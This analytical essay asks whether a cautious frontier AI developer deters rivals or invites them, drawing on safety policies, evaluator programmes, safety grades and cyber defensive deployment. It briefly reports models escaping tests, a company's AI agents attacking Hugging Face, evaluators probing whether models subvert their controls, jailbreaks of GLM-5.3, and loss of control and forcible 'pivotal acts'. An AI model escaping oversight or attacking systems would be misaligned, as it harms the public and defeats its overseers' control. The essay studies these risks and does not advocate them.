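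If investors will fund only three or four frontier developers, Anthropic may still be taking a place that would otherwise have gone to a less careful company, as Karnofsky's argument about capital implies. But that number does not look fixed. Investors put billions into Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab when Anthropic was already well established and neither startup had much to sell.

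Entering behind the frontier can also help a company reach it later. DeepSeek and Moonshot began with models well behind the frontier and have used the experience, reputation and recruits they gained to come within months of it. A leader that ignores cheap competitors because they are behind may later find some of them at the frontier, particularly if it slows down or a government pays for their chips.

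## Whether safety practices spread from the leader to its rivals

A leader that cannot keep newcomers out may still influence how they behave. Dario Amodei's idea of a "race to the top" depends on rivals matching the practices that win Anthropic recruits and customers. Companies publish and date their safety policies, so we can check which company adopted one first. We can't tell from the dates why the others followed, because governments also asked for some of the same practices and developers were seeing alarming behaviour in their own models.

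### Frontier safety policies

In a *frontier safety policy*, a developer explains how it will test whether its models have become dangerous and what safeguards it will add if they have. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. The evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

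A few days after Google DeepMind's release, sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul, including Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to publish such policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that month, and xAI published a draft. By early 2026, eleven companies had followed Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

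OpenAI may have been reacting to Anthropic, since it moved quickly enough and its framework has much the same structure. But it may instead have been responding to the British government, which had asked the leading developers to set out their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. The week before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was working on a framework. For the later adopters, the Paris deadline is a better explanation than Anthropic's example. They could have copied the RSP at any time in the previous seventeen months, but most waited until their promise to governments was due.

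Still, Anthropic had already shown that a company would accept what governments were asking for. Williams and Freund add that these company frameworks became a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A leader can therefore influence its rivals by giving legislators a working example, and this influence may reach developers that never compete with it for staff. It does not reach all of them, however. Z.ai and Mistral both signed in Seoul, but more than two years later the Future of Life Institute was still urging each of them, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), to publish a full framework.

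### Risk reports and interpretability

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model at release, a Risk Report assesses the danger from all of Anthropic's public models and some that only its staff use. It also explains why the company thinks the benefits justify going ahead. Williams and Freund wrote soon afterwards that no other frontier company did this in a structured way.

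The practice may spread through law before it spreads by example. Williams and Freund point out that SB 53 and the European code of practice already require companies to give regulators broadly similar information. OpenAI has since started writing safety cases for its training and internal use of models, which cover some of the same material. Anthropic's reports are not an obvious cause, because OpenAI started after its own models had broken out of tests, and engineers in fields such as nuclear power have written safety cases for decades. OpenAI has also gone first, publishing a long system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before Anthropic's model card for Claude 2.

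*Interpretability* researchers try to work out from a model's internal activity how it reaches its answers. Amodei has often used this work as an example of the race to the top. In October 2023 Anthropic described a way to separate the activity of a small model into thousands of recognisable features, and in May 2024 it applied the method to one of its commercial models. OpenAI published similar work on GPT-4 about two weeks later, and Google DeepMind released tools for its Gemma models that July.

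OpenAI cannot have done that work in two weeks. It may have been responding to the 2023 paper, but a separate group had published much the same method a few weeks before Anthropic did. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, did influential work on the subject at Google and then at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. So the leader strengthened a field its rivals were already working in, and they kept investing in it partly because it helps them find faults in their models. This fits what Holden Karnofsky expected, which is that rivals will copy safety measures that are cheap or useful. Some of the index's reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention", and it is unclear how much this research reduces the danger.

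### Evaluators inside the companies

An *embedded evaluator* works inside a developer with access much like an employee's, instead of testing a nearly finished model from outside. On 12 September 2026, as part of his call for pacing, Amodei said that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators. Other leaders soon supported the idea. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, links to posts on X by Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The post numbers, which encode posting times, show that Musk posted about an hour after Amodei, Altman after two and a half hours, Hassabis after nine and Nadella after thirty.

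This practice is the most direct example of rivals following Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's. But OpenAI had already taken some steps in that direction. For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026) published in June, OpenAI supplied the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version, and answered questions about its practices, though METR needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff before publishing.

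That summer's incidents had also made outside testing of finished models look inadequate. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An executive who rejected embedded evaluators in September would have had to defend the old testing arrangements just after they had failed. The shared threat probably made the idea hard to refuse, but Anthropic determined when and in what form the industry adopted it.

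Carrying out the pledges took longer. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had given METR employee-level access to its internal systems by mid-October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, but it offered them only "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on the assessment. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

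Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a partial version of embedded assessment, in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, had recommended continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

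The open letter calls for more than this, including evaluators who have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees and no other significant business with the company. Goodfire fits the condition about other business poorly, because it sells interpretability tools, OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for over $5 billion, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. So a rival can copy a leader's announcement within hours and then adopt a weaker version of the practice. The weaker version is still worth having, since no law forced OpenAI to accept any of these evaluators.

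### The promise to pause

Practices can also spread from less cautious developers to the leader. Under the original RSP, Anthropic was to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, but some stronger ones, including security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the whole industry.

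Anthropic explains its reasoning in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic had another reason, which Williams and Freund find persuasive. Under the old rules, it had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

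Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected competition to make the promise too hard to keep. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Yet Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears, in which a rival forces it to choose between pausing and falling behind, "has not yet arisen".

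Critics think the change will weaken other developers' promises too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive because they had never expected Anthropic to pause and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would break. They also think that if this really is a collective action problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

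By July the Future of Life Institute's researchers had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost". OpenAI and Google had made parts of their policies depend on what competitors do in early 2025, well before Anthropic's change, so the dates make it less clear that this is the race to the bottom led by Anthropic that it looks like. Zarkesh's explanation, that people who trust Anthropic feel a duty to keep it ahead, fits Anthropic's retreat better than the others'.

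Anthropic has also moved towards its competitors' practices on customer data. It used to delete most consumer conversations within about 30 days and did not train on them by default. In August 2025 it began asking consumer users to allow training, with the option preselected, and extended storage to five years for those who agreed. It said the data would improve its models and help it detect misuse. OpenAI already trained on consumer chats unless users opted out. Privacy has little to do with catastrophic risk, but this is an example of a leader adopting its rivals' commercially useful practice after years of doing without it.

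### Clauses that a rival can trigger

Some developers reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar ones. Williams and Freund describe how Anthropic broadened its version of this exception. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Under a footnote in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also make the case for regulation to the American government.

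Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and its safeguards would have to remain stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's broad clause came first, and its competitors followed within about six months. OpenAI had published its own framework three months after the original RSP, and Google DeepMind had done so after eight. If this timing is evidence that rivals copy Anthropic's caution, it should be equally good evidence that they copy its exceptions. The companies may also have reached the same conclusion independently, since they face the same competition.

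The usual defence of these clauses is that once a rival has released a dangerous model, one more adds little risk. This is true for some kinds of misuse, but not for accidents or loss of control. If the danger is a criminal who needs only one unguarded model, the rival has already supplied it and a second adds little. But suppose, with invented figures, that each model carries an independent risk of catastrophe, 2% with good safeguards and 10% without them. If the rival has already released a model without safeguards, dropping them from the second model raises the total risk from 11.8% to 19%. That is an increase of 7.2 percentage points, compared with 8 if the rival had released nothing. Anthropic's 2024 clause covered its threshold for automated AI research as well as those for weapons.

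Version 3 also reverses the starting point. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if competitors lagged. It now starts with weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every developer cares only about matching the others, both rules allow the same two stable outcomes, in which everyone is strict or everyone is lax. But because the new rule starts from the lax outcome instead of the strict one, some developer now has to strengthen its safeguards first for everyone to become strict.

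An appendix to the policy contains two commitments to delay development and deployment. Both apply to "highly capable" models, broadly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

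Neither of Anthropic's two commitments would have much force in December 2026. The first depends on Anthropic having a clear lead, which it can hardly claim when OpenAI matches its releases within about a week. The second does not apply if even one competitor at the frontier is careless. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to. The first commitment gives some support to the deterrence view, since Anthropic would have to be more cautious if it were further ahead.

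The appendix also commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard, but only if the safeguard is clearly better than Anthropic's own and costs about the same. Williams and Freund consider this a real contribution to a race to the top and would like other companies to copy it. However, Anthropic need not delay a model while it catches up.

### Amodei's answer to Nathan Calvin

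In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at Encode AI, asked in effect what kind of company Anthropic was. Anthropic had been circulating a draft bill in Congress that critics thought too weak. Calvin listed nine complaints, including $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the abandoned pause commitment, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

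In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replied by citing nine commercially costly decisions. Three were political: backing SB 53, publishing an essay on AI policy, and supporting export controls. The others were applying strict biological safeguards, delaying the Mythos-class models, refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude, refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, publishing detailed reports, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund.

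SB 53 has the clearest effect on rivals, because it binds other large developers too. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger law than the one that passed. Export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, but the American government sets them and Anthropic only supports them. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-controlled customers should make it harder for Chinese developers to learn from Claude, although some have apparently got access through fraudulent accounts. The essay will affect competitors only if governments act on it.

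The remaining decisions mostly constrained Anthropic alone, but two are less clear. Anthropic switched on stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI strengthened its own that July, when it could no longer rule out that a new model would give dangerous help. OpenAI was following its own policy, but it had written that policy after Anthropic's, so Anthropic may have influenced it indirectly. The second case is OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" at first. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the American government had asked for this limit, as it had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI was therefore not simply copying the cautious release of Mythos, though it appeared to be.

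Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business that predated his call for pacing. He defended the changes to the RSP as necessary flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better, including the draft bill. Mowshowitz agrees that the nine decisions had significant drawbacks but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

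His list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but weaker evidence that competitors follow. Several of the actions Calvin complains about affect competitors more, because a leader that buys enormous amounts of computing power and automates its research gives them a reason to do the same. Anthropic's draft bill could also have affected them by overriding parts of state law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's head of federal affairs says the company wants to override state law only in exchange for a strong national standard, and promises to revise the wording.

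### Do newer developers score lower?

About twice a year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI development, asks a panel of independent experts to grade developers' safety practices. The July 2026 edition covers evidence up to 3 June, so it leaves out the summer's incidents and the embedded evaluators. On its scale, an A is 4 and a C is 2.

| Developer | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score | Answered the survey in 2026 |
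|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

The three companies with failing grades are the only ones in the table founded in 2023 or later. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is the obvious exception to any pattern of newer companies getting worse grades. The most recent entrants, such as Meituan and Xiaomi, are not graded.

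Part of the difference may reflect how open the companies are. The panel relies mainly on public documents and a survey, so a developer that tests carefully but publishes nothing would score badly. The four companies that did not answer the survey have the four lowest scores. However, some failures are hard to explain this way. Reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI and no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions.

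The gap at the top has narrowed since the first edition in 2024, when Anthropic had a C and the other five developers D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. OpenAI is now about a third of a grade behind Anthropic, and ahead of it on assessing risks, because it runs a broader set of tests and works with more outside testers. Further down, only Meta improved between December and July, while xAI and DeepSeek dropped to an F, a grade DeepSeek also had in an earlier edition reported by Stocktwits. Small changes in grade mean little, because the Institute gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text, the panel gained a member in 2026, and the criteria now include military use and major incidents.

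Amodei's hiring mechanism would produce roughly this pattern. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete with Anthropic for the same researchers and have come closest to its practices, whereas DeepSeek and Mistral recruit mostly elsewhere. But xAI also recruits in California and has one of the lowest scores. An owner who doesn't care about a practice can apparently ignore the pressure from hiring, at least while he can offer recruits plenty of money.

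Anthropic's first place is more believable because the Institute's president signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which criticizes the company. Anthropic's C+ is also consistent with that criticism. The highest grade any company in the table received for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival was a D+.

### How far written policy predicts conduct

A safety policy can change what a company does. Anthropic says its RSP forced it to do difficult work, and Karnofsky has stressed how much effort went into the safeguards Anthropic activated in May 2025. The policy had specified such safeguards long before Anthropic had a model that needed them.

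But a company that writes its own rules can change them when they become inconvenient. On 14 May 2025, eight days before announcing those safeguards, Anthropic revised the RSP so that the required security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the dangers in question did not depend on that kind of theft. In October 2024 it had removed protection against distillation from a lower security standard, saying its models were not yet dangerous enough to need it. Sixteen months later it accused Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between 2023 and July 2026. Some changes made it stricter, including one that let the trust that helps oversee the company demand outside review of a Risk Report.

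Other companies' policies give executives even more discretion. The index's reviewers want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the internal group that advises on safety, and they could not determine who at Google DeepMind can halt a release without executive approval. The Institute concludes that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". If so, the number of developers with a safety policy overstates how far safety practices have spread.

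Companies can also behave better than their written policies require. Anthropic delayed a large training run in the same year that it withdrew its promise to pause, and OpenAI twice stopped some of its training that summer and autumn. Incidents and public attention seem to have influenced these decisions more than anything the companies had written beforehand. Until recently, outsiders had to rely largely on the companies' own accounts of such decisions. METR's staff at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI can now compare some of those accounts with internal records. Apollo's four months at OpenAI run until about March 2027.

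## Whether a leader can protect against developers it does not deter

A careless developer does less harm if the rest of the world is ready for its models, so a cautious leader might reduce the danger even if rivals ignore its example. Suppose the leader is the first to build a model that can break into well-protected computers. It gives access only to the people who maintain important software, who use the model to find and fix weaknesses. By the time a careless follower releases an equally capable model, attackers have much less to exploit. This is *defensive deployment*, the use of advanced AI to make the world harder to harm.

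The plan assumes that the leader keeps reaching new abilities first, even though any given ability keeps getting cheaper to build. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain how both can be true in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips and algorithms let more developers afford a given level of performance (the *access effect*) and let a developer with a fixed budget build something better (the *performance effect*). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. If training costs for a dangerous language model fell as fast, one that cost $10 billion to train would cost $50 million four years later. Many companies could afford that, but a company still spending $10 billion would by then have a far more capable model to defend with.

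The leader's advantage shrinks once further progress stops being useful, as it did long ago for programs that read handwritten digits. Pilz and colleagues think that a leader might still be able to protect against attackers by using its larger supply of chips to run many more copies of its model than they could.

Vitalik Buterin argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without depending on a leader. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". A company that decides alone who may use its best model is neither decentralized nor democratic, so his proposal supports the aim of defensive deployment but not the reliance on one developer. He also doesn't treat defensive technology as sufficient. According to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive, he proposes legal liability for those who build, supply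 and use AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through industrial computing hardware.

### How much time defenders need

A repair helps only if it reaches people's computers before attackers get the new capability. For a single flaw, this means that

L > a + f + r + i.

*L* is the leader's lead over the first developer whose model attackers can freely use. The leader takes time *a* to give defenders access. Defenders then take *f* to find and confirm a flaw, *r* to repair it and *i* to get the repair installed. A rival that keeps its model behind strong safeguards does not end this lead while the safeguards hold.

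*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a mid-2026 study by the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, was about as good at cyberattacks as an Anthropic model from February.

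Suppose defenders get access immediately, take a month to find a flaw and two weeks to repair it, and users install the repair within six weeks. The total is three months, which is within even a four-month lead. If the leader first spends two months arranging access, the total rises to five months, which is too long for a four-month lead but still within a seven-month one. A hospital that takes six months to install the repair is too late even with a seven-month lead and immediate access, because its total is seven and a half months.

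The leader has the least control over whether users install repairs. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing the details, or until about 45 days after a repair comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to update. But attackers can learn where the flaw was from the repair itself. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, an open-weight model built its attacks from the published repairs alone.

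### The staged release of Mythos

Anthropic tried defensive deployment in 2026. It had Mythos-class models in February, and in early April it announced Project Glasswing, under which about 50 organisations could use one of them, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in important software. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The general release came that month, so the later partners had at most four weeks' head start over other customers.

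The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

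Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and agreed that about 62% were serious, which implies nearly 3,900 serious flaws in all. Anthropic had reported 530 to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. Maintainers had repaired 97 of 1,596 flaws of all severities, according to figures that Coopersmith (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

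These were early figures, and Anthropic expected many more repairs within the usual 90 days. Its dashboard later showed 421 repairs, though the security company VulnCheck could find only 202 in the underlying list. Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic security tool used a weaker model that was already on sale to repair over 2,100 flaws.

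A four-month lead could be long enough to repair any one serious flaw but too short to repair the whole backlog. Anthropic says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to repair on average, but maintainers cannot work on every flaw at once. If they repaired 500 serious flaws a month, 3,900 would take them nearly eight months, and users would still have to install the repairs. Fixing the worst flaws first helps a lot, but someone has to judge correctly which ones attackers will want to exploit.

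Competitors caught up quickly. AISI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, with Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. In August the Chinese company Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it gave selected security partners two weeks to evaluate the model before releasing the weights. Anyone could download the model by early September, about five months after Glasswing began. That is probably enough time for large companies to fix the worst flaws in their own products, but not enough to clear the open-source backlog.

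GLM-5.3 seems close to Mythos Preview at this kind of work. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic published their study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, and sells a competing product, so it has an interest in this comparison. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks.

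By 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of linked attacks might also mean that the head start worked, that attackers need more than a month to use a new tool, or that victims cannot tell which model an attacker used. The summer's best-known AI intrusion, the attack on Hugging Face, came from the agents of a leading developer, OpenAI. The company admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

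The leader's caution matters more here than in keeping newcomers out, because a careless leader might well have sold Mythos Preview to attackers and defenders on the same day. But Anthropic could not have protected defenders' head start by itself, because OpenAI had a comparable model the same month. If OpenAI had released that model without safeguards, defenders would have had almost no time. The plan therefore works only if every developer ahead of the open-weight models is reasonably careful, and Anthropic can guarantee only its own conduct.

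### The cost of hurried repairs

On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter asked everyone to use the "defenders' window", and many did, but some of them broke their own systems in the process.

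Experts blamed hurried repairs for some of the technology outages that November. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Such repairs can change core parts of a system, so a rushed one may stop it from working. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some repairs for flaws found by AI caused system failures. If one repair in a thousand causes an outage, a company that makes 60 repairs a month will have an outage about every 17 months, and one that makes 1,200 will have more than one a month.

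An outage is usually much less harmful than a successful attack, so the repairs may still have been worth it. But a company that had to shut down because of a bad repair will probably test the next one longer before installing it, which gives attackers more time. Anthropic recommends some measures that don't depend on any single repair, such as stricter default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed activity logs. These also offer some protection against flaws that nobody has found yet.

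### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, according to their joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They told the American government promptly, restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

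The American standards agency has already approved a replacement, *post-quantum* cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses. Almost all the remaining work is installing it, whereas defenders of ordinary software have to find each flaw and write a repair. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their systems several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems sooner. So two rich companies that know exactly what is wrong may need up to seven months. Banks, government offices and the makers of devices that rarely receive updates will probably need longer.

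AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by up to seven months in cybersecurity, though the lag could be quite different for this kind of mathematics. The two companies found the weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third developer could find them too. If the weaknesses affect the encryption of messages, an attacker who stores internet traffic today could also read it later, even after new cryptography is in place.

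The announcement may have shortened the lead, because other developers now know there is something to find, even if they don't know the method. But if the companies had said nothing, few organisations would have hurried to replace cryptography that appeared to work. The companies and the government also had to say enough to get people to act without causing panic, and they did not entirely succeed. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets. Deciding what to disclose had been easier in July, when Anthropic described two new attacks openly because neither affected any system in use (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026).

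The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is persuasive if adversaries are a few months behind. But if nobody else could have found the weaknesses for ten years, looking for them early would mainly create a secret that someone might steal while the old cryptography was still in use. The companies clearly believe adversaries are close behind, since they stress that American laboratories are not the only ones.

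### Biological weapons and loss of control

Software suits defensive deployment because attackers and defenders can find a flaw with the same search, and one repair can be copied to millions of machines. Biology suits it less well. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. A cure also has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to emergency approval, which was exceptionally fast but still longer than the current lead over open-weight models.

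Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling what an attacker would need besides knowledge, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting some laboratory equipment. Better ventilation would also help against diseases nobody has identified yet. Governments and suppliers would have to carry out most of these measures, many of which don't need a frontier model. A leader can therefore help more by showing governments what its models can do, before others have similar ones, than by using those models for defense.

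If a rival loses control of its own AI, the leader cannot fix the rival's model. Secure software helps only if the AI has to break into other people's computers, and it may not need to if its developer has already given it a data centre, internet access and the trust of its staff.

The leader could publish a reliable way to keep dangerous models under control, or strong evidence that ordinary training makes models seek power. Either could protect people from several developers at once, including some the leader has never dealt with. But those developers would have to use the method or believe the evidence, so publishing would protect least against the most reckless ones. A control method that made models more useful might also be commercially valuable, which would give the leader a reason to keep it secret.

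Pilz and colleagues also warn that the leader may be unable to control its own best models, in which case it could not safely lend them to defenders. If it refused to deploy them, falling costs would still let others build similar ones, and the more the leader spent on safety instead of capability, the smaller its advantage would become. Defensive deployment is therefore weakest against models that their developers can't control, the danger that most worries many of Anthropic's founders and critics.

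### Stopping others by force

Even good defence may only delay a catastrophe. Suppose careless developers create a 5% risk of catastrophe each year and defensive work cuts it to 2%. The risk over 20 years then falls from 64% to 33%. Someone who finds a one-in-three chance of catastrophe unacceptable may conclude that the leader should use its lead to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "pivotal act" is a proposal of this kind. His best-known illustration, not meant as an actual plan, is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train other AI systems.

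The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in a 2022 essay that merely intending such an act is harmful, because other developers and governments that learn of the intention have good reason to fear the company, distrust its offers of cooperation, and try to develop the capability first. This would worsen the race that the plan was meant to end. Critch thought it better to seek the same protection through governments and other institutions outside the company, with many people taking part in the decision.

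His objection applies even if the leader announces nothing. A company would have trouble hiding such a plan from hundreds of staff, and outsiders may suspect a plan where none exists, as CA23's reading of Anthropic's strategy shows.

A supporter of forcible prevention could answer that the race is already dangerous and that success would end the danger for good. Suppose the race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, and rivals who fear the leader's intention raise it to 45% by hurrying. Even if forcible prevention removed the whole risk when it worked, it would have to work at least a third of the time just to bring the total back to 30%. It would have to work more often still, because rivals would start taking the extra risks before the leader was ready to act. These figures also leave out the risk of war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage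 a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. If they are right, the leader might be attacked before it acts.

The objection is strongest when rivals are close enough to respond, as they are now. A leader years ahead might act before anyone could stop it, but that would give one company power over everyone else. Critch's alternative depends on governments, which may move too slowly or fail to agree.

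American export controls are an existing, mild form of forcible prevention. A government imposes them under law, and they don't destroy anyone's chips. If they put the most worrying developers three months further behind the leader, software maintainers get three more months to make repairs. They also give China another reason to build its own chips.

Using a model for defense can look threatening too, because a model that finds flaws can also exploit them. Anthropic consults the American government about Project Glasswing and the cryptographic weaknesses. A Chinese official has no easy way to check whether American agencies use what they learn to attack before the flaws are repaired. Repairs to open-source software protect people in both China and the United States, so a leader can reassure its rivals somewhat by distributing repairs everywhere and keeping flaws secret only until the repairs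 are ready.

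## Observations that would tell the two views apart

The deterrence and invitation views imply different behavior from rivals when a careful leader pulls ahead, raises its standards or holds a model back. The table lists these differences as testable predictions. The last three rows list events that both sides expect, so observing one of them wouldn't favor either view.

| Observation | Deterrence view expects | Invitation view expects | How to measure it |
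|---|---|---|---|
| Founding and funding of frontier developers after the leader makes a big advance | New developers get a smaller share of AI investment | New developers get a larger share | Companies raising at least $1 billion to train frontier models, and their share of all AI investment |
| Rivals' testing time as the lead changes | Little change, or longer tests | Shorter tests when the lead widens, longer ones when it narrows, at least for rivals close enough to catch up | Days from finished model to first use by staff, and to release |
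| Rivals' spending on safety | The share rises after the leader raises its own | The share falls as rivals move people and chips to capability research | Safety's share of technical staff and computing power |
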